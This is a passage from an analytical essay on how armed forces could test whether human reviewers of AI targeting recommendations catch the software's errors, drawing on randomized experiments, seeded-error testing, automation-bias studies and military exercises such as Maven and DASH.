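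In a randomized test, the tester assigns each case by chance to the machine alone, a person alone, or both together. Comparing the pair with the machine alone shows whether human review improves on attacking everything the machine recommends, and comparing the pair with the person alone shows whether the machine helps. Because the assignment is random, a difference in results is unlikely to come from one group having had easier cases.

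A responsible force would not let a program bomb real buildings to fill the machine-alone group. It could run the test in simulation, although reviewers would then know that nobody would die. It could also record which targets the program would have attacked by itself, without attacking them, but it would then need another way to learn whether each target was genuine.

**Seeded errors.** A tester can add wrong recommendations to the ordinary queue, such as a school canteen presented as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports use a similar method. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that weapons and bombs rarely turn up in passengers' bags, so many airports project pre-recorded images of them onto some X-ray images. Many countries require this, and airports also use the results to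 identify officers who detect too few threats. Screeners learn immediately whether they detected or missed a projected threat. The EDPS recommends the method as a model for keeping overseers of automated decisions alert.

Some of the projected images look unrealistic because of visual flaws or an implausible scenario, so screeners could learn to recognise the insertion instead of the bomb. Reviewers could learn to recognise seeded targets in the same way, and those targets would contain only the kinds of mistake that the testers thought of. A test that uses only seeded errors measures *d* but not *f*. Reviewers who reject everything would pass it, so testers also need to include recommendations that are certainly correct.

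Seeding is much more dangerous in targeting than at an airport. If a screener misses a projected bomb, no real bomb gets through. If a reviewer approves a seeded target, the order could reach an aircraft, and there may be a real building at that address. The force would need a lock that stops every seeded target whatever the reviewer decides, and would have to prove that it works before seeding any. A separate practice queue avoids this risk, but reviewers would know they are being tested.

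For some errors, the file that reviewers see contains contrary evidence, such as a photograph of children queuing with trays at the canteen. For others, the program has left that evidence out. A test should include both kinds of error but score them separately, because the first score measures the reviewers' performance and the second measures what the force has arranged for them to see.

**Replay of past cases.** A force can take old files for which investigators later established the truth and give them to reviewers who did not work on them. This endangers nobody, and the force can give one group twenty minutes per file and another group two, which is hard to arrange in a live operation. But investigators examine only some attacks, and they probably examine conspicuous disasters more often than other attacks. Reviewers may recognise a notorious case, and the file may contain facts that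 staff added later. The recommendations also come from the version of the software in use at the time.

It would be sensible to use replay and random assignment before a system goes into service, when mistakes harm no one, and seeded errors once it is in use. The seeded errors would show whether reviewers who did well in calm test conditions still do well in the third month of a campaign.

### What comparisons outside the military have found

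Researchers in other fields have often compared people, machines and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

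Two of the tasks they describe show how much the effect of human review depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task alone. The same researchers ran both with the same interface, and in each the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent, so human review improved on the AI's answers. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people with the AI 69 per cent, so human review made the result worse than the AI's alone.

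The pooled results follow the same pattern. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement, but they did not test this.

If a force buys software because it identifies targets better than its analysts do, the pooled results suggest that adding a human check will lower average accuracy. But a bombed apartment block and a missed truck count as one error each in average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues say it may be worth keeping people in the process if they prevent rare but very serious mistakes, even when the AI is more accurate overall. The experiments also varied enormously, and the participants included crowdworkers, students and doctors. The averages are a reason to test a targeting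 system before trusting its reviewers, but they can't predict the result.

They provide even less evidence about dividing tasks in advance. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each judged the whole case, and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between them beforehand. Those combinations did slightly better than the better partner alone, by 0.22, but the uncertainty range ran from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87.

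An update with far more data gives some support to dividing the work. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked only at generative AI and gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. They again did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, by 0.35, in the 171 results that allowed the comparison. Experiments that divided some of the work had better outcomes on both measures. The researchers call this finding exploratory because those experiments may also have differed in other ways. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Dividing the work looks more promising than having people and AI both do all of it, but these results don't show which targeting tasks to give to each.

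In the earlier of the two analyses, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its advice, but in the later one, AI with explanations helped people more. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose less accurately when a program recommended the wrong antidepressant treatment and gave a simple, easily understood explanation. Explanations may help when the program is right but do harm when it is wrong. An average over all cases can hide this difference, which separate figures for *d* and *f* would show.

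### Finding out what the target was

All of these measures need ground truth, which is often missing in war. Suppose a force investigates all 895 attacks its reviewers approved in the example and finds that 40 hit the wrong target. It still cannot calculate the detection rate, because nobody has investigated the 105 recommendations the reviewers rejected. The rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 105 were correct, to 72 per cent (105 of 145 errors), if all were wrong.

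The force therefore has to investigate a random sample of rejected targets as well as approved ones. It could give the sample to a separate team with several days and additional sources. The team's verdict would stand in for the truth, but it could be wrong, especially if the team relied on the same intercepted calls behind the program's error. After an attack, investigators may have wreckage and witnesses, but fewer documents and fewer people to question. Secrecy also limits who can see the data.

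The EDPS also points out that when reviewers check a sample of decisions after the fact, the harm may have happened by the time they find a mistake, and mistakes outside the sample may never be found. A late correction to a welfare payment still helps, but an inquiry after an air strike can at best prevent another mistake.

Some parts of the commander's task have no ground truth, unlike the question of whether a building housed a drone workshop. For example, two competent legal advisers may disagree about whether twelve expected deaths would be excessive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the same obstacle with fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once.

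A tester can still check whether such a judgement responds to the facts. Two groups of reviewers could receive files on the furniture workshop that are identical except that one version shows a queue outside the bakery next door at the planned hour. If both groups approve the attack equally often, the reviewers probably give the queue no weight. This test is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. The test can't show that the reviewers have set the right threshold for approving an attack.

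### Rare errors and small samples

Reviewers are harder to test when the program they check rarely fails. People who monitor such a system become less attentive, an effect that the EDPS calls well documented. Reviewers may therefore catch a larger share of errors in a test where one in ten recommendations is wrong than in daily work where one in a hundred is. They may also catch more than usual if they know they are being tested that day. Airports reduce this second problem by mixing the projected images into ordinary shifts, so that screeners know tests occur but not when.

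A perfect score on a small test is also weak evidence that reviewers rarely miss errors. Suppose reviewers catch all 30 errors that a tester has seeded. Reviewers who miss one error in ten would still have about a 4 per cent chance of doing this, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate is below roughly 10 per cent. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the reviewers would have to catch about 300 seeded errors without a miss.

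To keep conditions realistic, the tester might seed only one error in every hundred recommendations, so 300 errors would require 30,000 recommendations. The division of tasks in the workshop example allows twenty minutes for each identification, so reviewing them would take 10,000 hours. Reviewers would work some of those hours in live operations anyway, but collecting the result may take months, and a software update in the meantime can make it obsolete. Seeding errors more often gives a faster result, but the reviewers tested are then more alert than usual.

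The calculation also assumes that the reviewers are alike. If ten people share the 30 errors, each sees three. One reviewer who approves everything would probably show up in the total, but one who misses a quarter of all errors has a 42 per cent chance of catching all three. Comparing two procedures takes even more data. A tester needs roughly 350 wrong recommendations for each procedure to reliably tell a detection rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent.

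When reviewers let errors through, the force has to find out why. According to Gaube and colleagues, a person can intervene only if the relevant information is available, they notice it and interpret it correctly, they are able to act, and there is an action that would work. The remedy depends on which condition was missing, since more training won't help an analyst whose screen leaves out the photograph of the canteen, and a better screen won't help if the analyst's superior punishes rejections.

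Adding a second reviewer is a common remedy. If each reviewer independently catches 60 per cent of the errors and either can reject a target, only 16 of the 100 wrong recommendations pass instead of 40. The number of correct targets they reject rises from 45 to about 88. The gain shrinks if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and is reassured by it, or if both read the same misleading file. The EDPS therefore distinguishes checks made one after the other from checks made in parallel, where neither reviewer knows the other's verdict. A seeded-error test can show how independent the two reviewers are.

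### Who has to prove that review works

Green argues that institutions have no right to assume that their staff know their job, though a force may prefer to do so because tests on this scale are expensive. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in areas such as courts, policing and welfare, and concluded that most research shows people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. None of the policies he found required testing people and the algorithm together before use. Oversight should therefore be considered ineffective until the agency that relies on it has shown that it works.

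He proposes that developers first test the algorithm with ordinary people in a laboratory, to find the worst problems cheaply, and then with the professionals who will use it. If the evidence shows that the algorithm improves the professionals' decisions and that they can oversee it, the agency publishes a report and seeks approval from the public or an elected body. The agency keeps monitoring how people respond to the algorithm once it is in use.

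Parts of this method don't suit targeting well. Ordinary people recruited online can't interpret drone video, and a public report on a targeting program would tell the enemy a good deal. A force at war will also object that it cannot wait, and could add that nobody demands such proof of analysts who choose targets without software. This last objection has some merit and is a reason to include the person-alone group in the test, but it does not justify skipping the test. The force tells the public that its reviewers are a safeguard, and only the force has the reviewers, software and files needed to check that claim.

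A checklist is an easier way to assess human review. In Langer and colleagues' example, an auditor confirms that the overseer has been trained, knows about the tendency to trust machines too much, and has a stop button. A reviewer who approves everything could still pass all three checks. Testing reviewers' actual performance avoids this problem, but it requires people trained in running experiments, the results may not apply in other settings, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with the checklist and adding a test where it gives no clear answer. For lethal decisions, a checklist seems useful mainly for ruling out systems where review is clearly ineffective, such as those that give reviewers no way to reject a target.

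A force also has to decide how much it expects of its reviewers. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding versions. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails. Error detection means recognising bad outputs and overriding them. Synergy requires people to also leave good outputs alone, so that the human and machine together outperform either one alone. A commander who tells the public that humans decide what to attack is promising at least error detection. People and machines achieved synergy on the bird photographs, but the average results in both meta-analyses fell short of it. Gaube and colleagues still list how to evaluate oversight as an open question.

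### Reasons for human control other than accuracy

Good reviewers can't fix a bad program. Green recounts that the Detroit police chief blamed a wrongful arrest on sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that his department's facial recognition system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. If detectives caught 90 per cent of those errors and never rejected a correct match, they would approve about ten wrong matches and four right ones out of every 100. Most of the people they pursued would still be the wrong people, even though a 90 per cent detection rate sounds excellent. Green also fears that effective review can make an unjust system harder to oppose, because its defenders can point to the safeguard. In targeting, a good test result might similarly stop people from asking whether a force should compile lists of people to kill at all.

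The detection rate measures only how well the human stops mistakes, which is one of the three jobs that Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human. It doesn't measure whether anyone can answer for the result. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the more often people and the program exchange questions and answers, the easier it becomes to explain the outcome, but the harder it becomes to say who is responsible for it. If the human only gives a single approval at the end, investigators can easily identify who approved the result, but that person may be a scapegoat who had two minutes and no access to the evidence.

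Besides accountability and the moral objection to letting machines decide whether to kill, some people care about consent, or about whether those affected can challenge a decision. People living near a target almost never can. Governments may also want human review because it reassures voters. A review that catches no errors can still reassure them, which is a good reason not to count reassurance as success.

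These purposes can conflict. If a targeting test had the same result as the test with hotel reviews, and the program made fewer mistakes alone than with its reviewers, people who want human review for moral reasons would have to say how many more mistaken attacks they would accept to keep it. Part of the conflict might disappear if software identified the workshop and the commander decided only whether to attack. But the commander would then rely on the software to know what the building is, and somebody would still have to test how often the software is wrong.

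## Controlled experiments: do people correct a machine's target identification?

In experiments on target identification, participants usually identify an image both before and after they receive advice. The researchers made the images, so they know the correct identification, which a force at war often does not. They also assign the advice at random, so if participants change their answers more often after one kind of advice than another, the advice is very probably the cause.

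### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave such a task to 236 cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using a guide to the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

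Participants first practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned each time whether they were right. Ten timed rounds followed, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds for an answer and some features partly or entirely hidden. After the first answer, a "team member" recommended an identification. Participants read that this team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training. The researchers randomised both parts of this description and whether the recommendation was right. Participants then saw a reminder of their first answer and gave a final one. In some rounds they learned instead that their team could not reach them, and the first answer stood.

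The cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time and the public 11.6 per cent. The paper's descriptive tables give 14 and 23 per cent for what looks like the same measure, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. The tables leave out the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, but this explains little of the difference, because the cadets' 14 per cent of advised rounds is still about 12 per cent of all rounds. Perhaps the lower figures count only changes towards the advice and the tables count every change, but that is a guess. On either measure, the cadets switched roughly 60 per cent as often as the public.

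Half of the AI's recommendations were right, so switching to follow one was not always a mistake. To find the mistakes, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9 per cent (143 of 1,592). These percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right, where this error was impossible. In a statistical model limited to wrong advice, the rate is 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so their true rate when the advice is wrong could plausibly be about 4 to 12 per cent.

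### Why 8 per cent is not the miss rate

The study's measure of automation bias leaves out errors that the cadet and the AI share. If a cadet mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy and the AI makes the same mistake, the cadet has no reason to switch, so the study records no automation bias even though the wrong identification goes through. The 92 per cent figure is therefore not the share of the machine's errors that the cadets caught.

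During practice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. By a rough calculation, if their first answers in the easier timed rounds were equally good, about 23 of every 100 wrong recommendations would have matched a cadet's own wrong answer. Cadets would have switched from a correct answer to the machine's wrong one in about eight more cases, so they would have detected about 69 per cent of the machine's errors. The public got only 52 per cent right during practice and, on the same assumption, would have detected about 34 per cent. Guessing between the two possible answers gives 50 per cent, which means that many of these people could hardly have checked the machine even if they had distrusted it completely.

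The study's figures for algorithm aversion have a similar problem. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's, and conclude that both groups were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. They counted it as aversion when someone received correct advice and did not switch answers. Judging by the number of rounds, this seems to include people who already had the right answer. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds. About 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, so about 519 of the easier ones should have, and the analysis includes 516. If it covered only disagreements, it should include about half as many.

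A cadet who correctly identifies an aircraft and then gets the same answer from the AI has not rejected any advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The counts point to a bigger problem. The study is good evidence that the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but it provides little evidence about how often either group rejected correct advice, which a force would need to know before calling the review an improvement.

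### What made the cadets different

The cadets also changed more of their answers when told on screen that the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent) than when told that the adviser was still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to them. The public switched at nearly the same rate for advisers described as well tested (11.7 per cent) and those described as still in testing (11.4 per cent).

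The statement about testing made the cadets almost twice as willing to change their minds, although the advice was right half the time whatever the description. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to give more weight to a tested system. In a real headquarters, however, staff would get such a statement from whoever approved the software. If the approval rested on tests in a desert and the war is in a city, the statement might mislead well-trained reviewers most.

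The reason the cadets did better is less clear. All cadets study military technology and get some instruction in AI, and they knew more about AI than the public did. They were also more enthusiastic about its benefits but more sceptical of its accuracy. More of the public agreed than disagreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by 27 percentage points, while more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 7 points.

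But the comparison between cadets and the public was not randomised. West Point selects its students, and 72 per cent of the cadets in the study were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public group. The cadets were also tested three years after the public group, when chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person probably still knows little about AI. That answers part of the objection, but seeing chatbots make things up could still have made people warier of a machine's advice.

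Kahn and colleagues' model adjusts for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. None of these predicted who followed wrong advice, but West Point cadets had about 60 per cent lower odds of doing so. The researchers suggest training as a likely cause but say they cannot prove it. A force could find out by randomly assigning half of its recruits to the training before they take the test.

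### A little knowledge of AI

The public group came from a much larger experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants changed their first answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn examined how this varied with a person's background in AI, which they measured with quiz questions and questions about exposure to AI, programming and the use of common applications.

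People with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They suggest that complete novices distrust the machine, beginners trust it too much, and people with more knowledge have a better idea of when to question it.

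Switching rates alone cannot establish this, since a person who switches may be correcting a mistake. The direction of the switches is more informative. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that replaced a wrong answer with a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50 per cent for those with little AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. The far end of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions entirely correctly.

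The curve suggests that a force that gives its reviewers a short introduction to AI might make them more deferential than if it gave them none. Horowitz and Kahn did not test this directly, because they compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and did not train anyone. The West Point analysis found no detectable effect of AI background, but it tested only for a linear effect and could have missed a curve.

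Skill at the task had a clearer effect. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong later switched their answers on an AI's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. The one exception was when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst, in which case people switched about 24 per cent of the time regardless of skill. A skilled reviewer may therefore resist a program's recommendation but accept it from a colleague who has already approved it, which is a reason to keep a second reviewer from seeing the first one's verdict.

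Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft in a real force, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. The cadets' results are a reason to expect a difference, so experiments on the public may exaggerate how often trained personnel follow wrong advice.

### A robot that disagreed at random

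Participants deferred to the machine far more in two experiments on simulated drone strikes. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight aerial photographs of buildings, each for 0.65 seconds and with a symbol marking the occupants as enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or ally and say how confident they were. A robot gave its own opinion, the participant answered again, the robot made a further comment, and the participant decided whether to fire a missile.

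The robot had not processed the pictures. It disagreed with the participant in half of the 12 trials, whether or not the participant was right. It had introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the final decisions were theirs. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the destruction caused by a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so that never firing would not be a safe choice.

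In the first experiment, 135 university students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 people recruited online did so in 67.3 per cent. When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer. Accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent for first answers to 53.8 per cent after a disagreement in the first experiment, and from 65 to 41.3 per cent in the second. Participants also reversed the decision to fire or withdraw that their first answer implied, doing so in 61.9 per cent of disagreements in the first experiment and 66.7 per cent in the second.

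The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, participants sat with either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it, and were equally deferential to both. In the second, some participants worked with a machine that looked nothing like a person and gave its verdict in a text box. They reversed their identification in 65.1 per cent of disagreements, compared with 67.9 per cent for participants with the talking humanoid. Staff at a targeting screen would also get a plain verdict in text, so they may be no less deferential than people working with a humanoid robot.

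Participants' opinion of the robot's intelligence mattered more, and those who rated it highly deferred to it more often. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.9. Nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right. Their only clue that they had misjudged these abilities was that a supposedly competent partner disagreed with them half the time, and most seem to have taken this as evidence that they themselves were wrong.

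Those who reversed their answers had also been less sure of them. In the first experiment, their average confidence had been 49 out of 100, against 66 for those who kept their answers. Someone who is unsure and believes the robot is good at the task acts reasonably in following it, but that belief is mistaken. A force could correct it by giving reviewers accurate figures on how often the software is wrong. Telling them that it is fallible, as the robot did, evidently achieves little.

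Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request, might help. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced overtrust. Yet their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its opinion. An early judgement may protect reviewers who can recheck the evidence, but the participants in these experiments could no longer see the symbol and had to rely on memory.

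### More automation, different wording

The engineer Mary Cummings had earlier studied a more complicated decision: which of the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missiles to divert to a new target. Controllers can redirect these missiles in flight, unlike earlier versions, and have to choose quickly. Tests of a simple prototype that helped with this choice revealed a potential for automation bias, and controllers did not necessarily perform better at higher levels of automation. A program that picks the missile saves the controller work only if the controller does not have to redo the comparison to check the choice.

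Small differences in on-screen wording may also affect how closely people check a machine's identification. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes an experiment in which people and an automated agent identified targets together. In one condition the agent reported what it "thinks" a target should be labelled, and in another it reported that it had already marked the target as friendly or enemy. Participants distrusted the agent most when it said "thinks". The paper suggests that this word may have made people wonder about the agent's reasons, which it never gave, whereas people may take a finished label at face value. If that is right, a program that displays "hostile" will get less scrutiny than one that displays "possibly hostile", even if both are equally unsure. A force that tests its reviewers should therefore use the exact wording of the live system.

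### Soldiers who trusted the machine too little

The largest of these military samples produced results in the opposite direction from the drone experiments. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers tested how a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting affected combat decisions. Schneier (2026) writes in *AI for Military Support* that they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage, rather than the automation bias that many people fear. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

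This evidence is important because the participants belonged to a force that uses such systems and worked with a realistic interface. It contradicts the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. But aversion is a mistake only if the rejected recommendation was right, and people often disagree about the right answer when a strike would kill many civilians. Someone who demands more from a machine than from a human analyst here may be scrutinizing the machine too much or the analyst too little.

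The effect of the explanations is ambiguous for the same reason. People who are less averse to the machine's recommendations approve more of them, which is an improvement only if the additional targets are genuine. In the EDPS's example, simple explanations for wrong advice misled the clinicians, so a targeting experiment would have to include wrong recommendations with persuasive explanations.

### Why the results differ

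The headline figures are further apart than the behaviour behind them, partly because the researchers counted different things.

| Experiment | Participants | Decision | Evidence available when the advice came | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Friendly or enemy aircraft | A guide to the visible features | Switched after 8.3% of wrong AI recommendations (easier rounds) |
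| Kahn and colleagues | 702 young members of the public | Same | Same | Switched after 18.2% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | 135 people, recruited among students | Enemies or civilians | Memory of a symbol shown for 0.65 seconds | Reversed 58.3% of disputed answers |
| Holbrook and colleagues, second experiment | 423 people online | Same | Same | Reversed 67.3% |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Combat decisions with a replica system | Explanations in some versions | Aversion, strongest with high collateral damage |

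Holbrook and colleagues counted only the cases in which the robot disagreed with the participant. In the aircraft task, the advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted the participant in about half of the rounds. If every change of answer happened in those rounds, the 9,000 adults switched in at most about 46 per cent of disagreements, and the cadets in at most about 28 per cent. These upper limits use the higher set of switching rates. They reduce the gap considerably, but participants in the drone experiments still deferred more.

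The most plausible explanation for the rest is what participants could check. Someone who doubts an identification in an easier aircraft round can compare the tail with the guide, but someone who has forgotten a symbol has nothing to compare. People in the aircraft task had also practised five times with feedback, so they had some idea of their own ability. In the first drone experiment, participants had one practice trial, in which the robot was programmed to agree with them, and this may have made it look reliable. The robot usually also commented on their choices, though the version with only a text box shows that these comments were not essential.

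If this explanation is right, it supports the part of a task division that specifies what each reviewer must see. An analyst who has dated photographs of the furniture workshop resembles a participant with the aircraft guide, while an analyst who has only a score resembles one trying to remember a symbol. But the experiments being compared also differed in their participants, instructions and advice. None of them varied the available evidence while keeping everything else the same. An experiment that did so would be the obvious next step and fairly cheap to run.

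The Israeli result also differs because approving a strike with high collateral damage involves a moral judgement as well as questions of fact, whereas identifying an aircraft is only a question of fact. People may hesitate to kill on a machine's recommendation even if they believe its information is correct. The drone experiments provide slight evidence of this hesitation. Participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to reverse their answer than those who had first identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be more resistant to bad advice to do harm than to bad advice to refrain from it.

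People probably trust machines more for some judgments than for others. A reviewer could accept without question that a building is a militia headquarters, then refuse to have it bombed because families live next door. But if the building is actually a clinic that looks empty at night, the same reviewer may see no moral reason to refuse. Tests of human review should therefore score identification and approval separately, since a task division already treats them as separate tasks.

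### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

Because these experiments used random assignment, they are strong evidence that a machine's advice can change what people believe they have seen, even when the advice is unrelated to the truth. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in a headquarters.

One difference is that the machine in the aircraft and drone tasks gave wrong advice about half the time, and no force would buy such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Reviewers of accurate software may therefore be worse at catching its rare mistakes than the cadets were at catching frequent ones. The experiments can't show how much worse, because the participants had no chance to get used to a machine that was nearly always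 right.

The experiments were also very short. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes, and their reward was a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the points in a course. Reviewers in a long campaign get tired, learn which mistakes the software tends to make, and hear about the ones that killed people. Some of these influences could make them accept more of its recommendations, and others fewer. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI, concludes that trust drops quickly after a failure and recovers slowly. A unit might therefore reject good recommendations for weeks after one bad strike, and an experiment lasting minutes would not detect this.

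All the participants in the aircraft and drone tasks answered alone. In a targeting cell, an analyst who doubts an identification has to convince a superior who may want the target approved, and procedures may require staff to accept any recommendation above a certain score. Kahn and colleagues point out that if orders tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not an individual's bias. They propose studying this through experiments with teams. They also propose experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, who may behave differently from cadets with no operational experience.

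Participants in the aircraft and drone tasks also gave their own answer before they got the advice, whereas a reviewer in a targeting cell typically starts from the machine's recommendation. The experiments therefore probably understate how much reviewers defer to the machine, although only a direct comparison of the two orders could confirm this.

The experiments also tested only one kind of error, in which a person accepts a machine's wrong recommendation. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not capture errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In targeting, one such error would be overlooking a bridge with no houses around it because the program never listed it. To test for these errors, researchers would have to let participants search for targets themselves and see whether they stop looking once the software has produced a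 list.

The aircraft and drone tasks did not require legal judgement either. Participants never had to decide whether the expected deaths were excessive, whether to wait until a street was empty, or whether another target would achieve the same result. Recognising the tail of an enemy aircraft does not show that a cadet can make these decisions. The Israeli experiments came closer by varying the collateral damage, and their participants became more reluctant as it rose. This suggests that people respond to civilian harm when they are shown it, but not that they would respond to harm the software had underestimated.

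## Exercises and time pressure: how much review fits into the time available

Armed forces have also run their own trials, in which trained staff work through whole scenarios with the kind of software they might use in a war. The organisers of the best-known American trials measured how quickly people and machines worked and, in some cases, how many of their plans were sound. They have not published how many of the software's mistakes the staff caught.

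### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers find and identify possible targets, narrow them down to the lawful ones, rank them, assign them to firing units and shoot. The exercises start with basic simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report for Georgetown University's CSET, Probasco (2024) writes that the corps matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps used about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

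Probasco does not explain what "performance" means here. The report describes how the Army bought and developed the software, based on interviews and a visit to one development exercise. It gives no time per target and no error rate, so a reader can't tell whether the two cells did the same work equally well. The Iraq cell also faced an enemy who hid, and civilians who might appear at any moment. Probasco's hundredfold difference is in staff, although Kahn and colleagues cite the report for the claim that Maven cut targeting time by a factor of 100. The distinction matters because cutting staff may remove reviewers, whereas saving time leaves more of it for review.

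Army leaders now want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared these equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds. The fictional furniture workshop needed 72 minutes of human attention before the strike, so handling a thousand such buildings in an hour would occupy 1,200 people. That figure is somewhat too high for a typical mix of targets, because staff can dismiss many at a glance, but they can't approve an attack on a building next to a bakery that quickly.

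The soldiers did have some control over the software. They noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate and had the developers improve it, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. But they were judging the program as a whole. Spotting one wrong target from a program that otherwise works well is a different skill, and Probasco reports no test of it.

### What the Air Force counted

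The US Air Force has published more figures from a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams get about two weeks to write a program for one narrow step of battle management, and military staff then test it in simulated combat in Las Vegas. Much of the public information comes from the Air Force's press office, which has an interest in the experiments' success.

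The first DASH, in April 2025, tested software for deciding which actions towards something on the battlefield are possible, permitted and desirable, from attacking it to rescuing it. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the average decision took a seventh of the time with the software. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did and made about as many errors. The unaided scenario came first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

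In the second experiment, that summer, teams of people alone competed against teams with software to choose a weapon for an identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the programs returned answers in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

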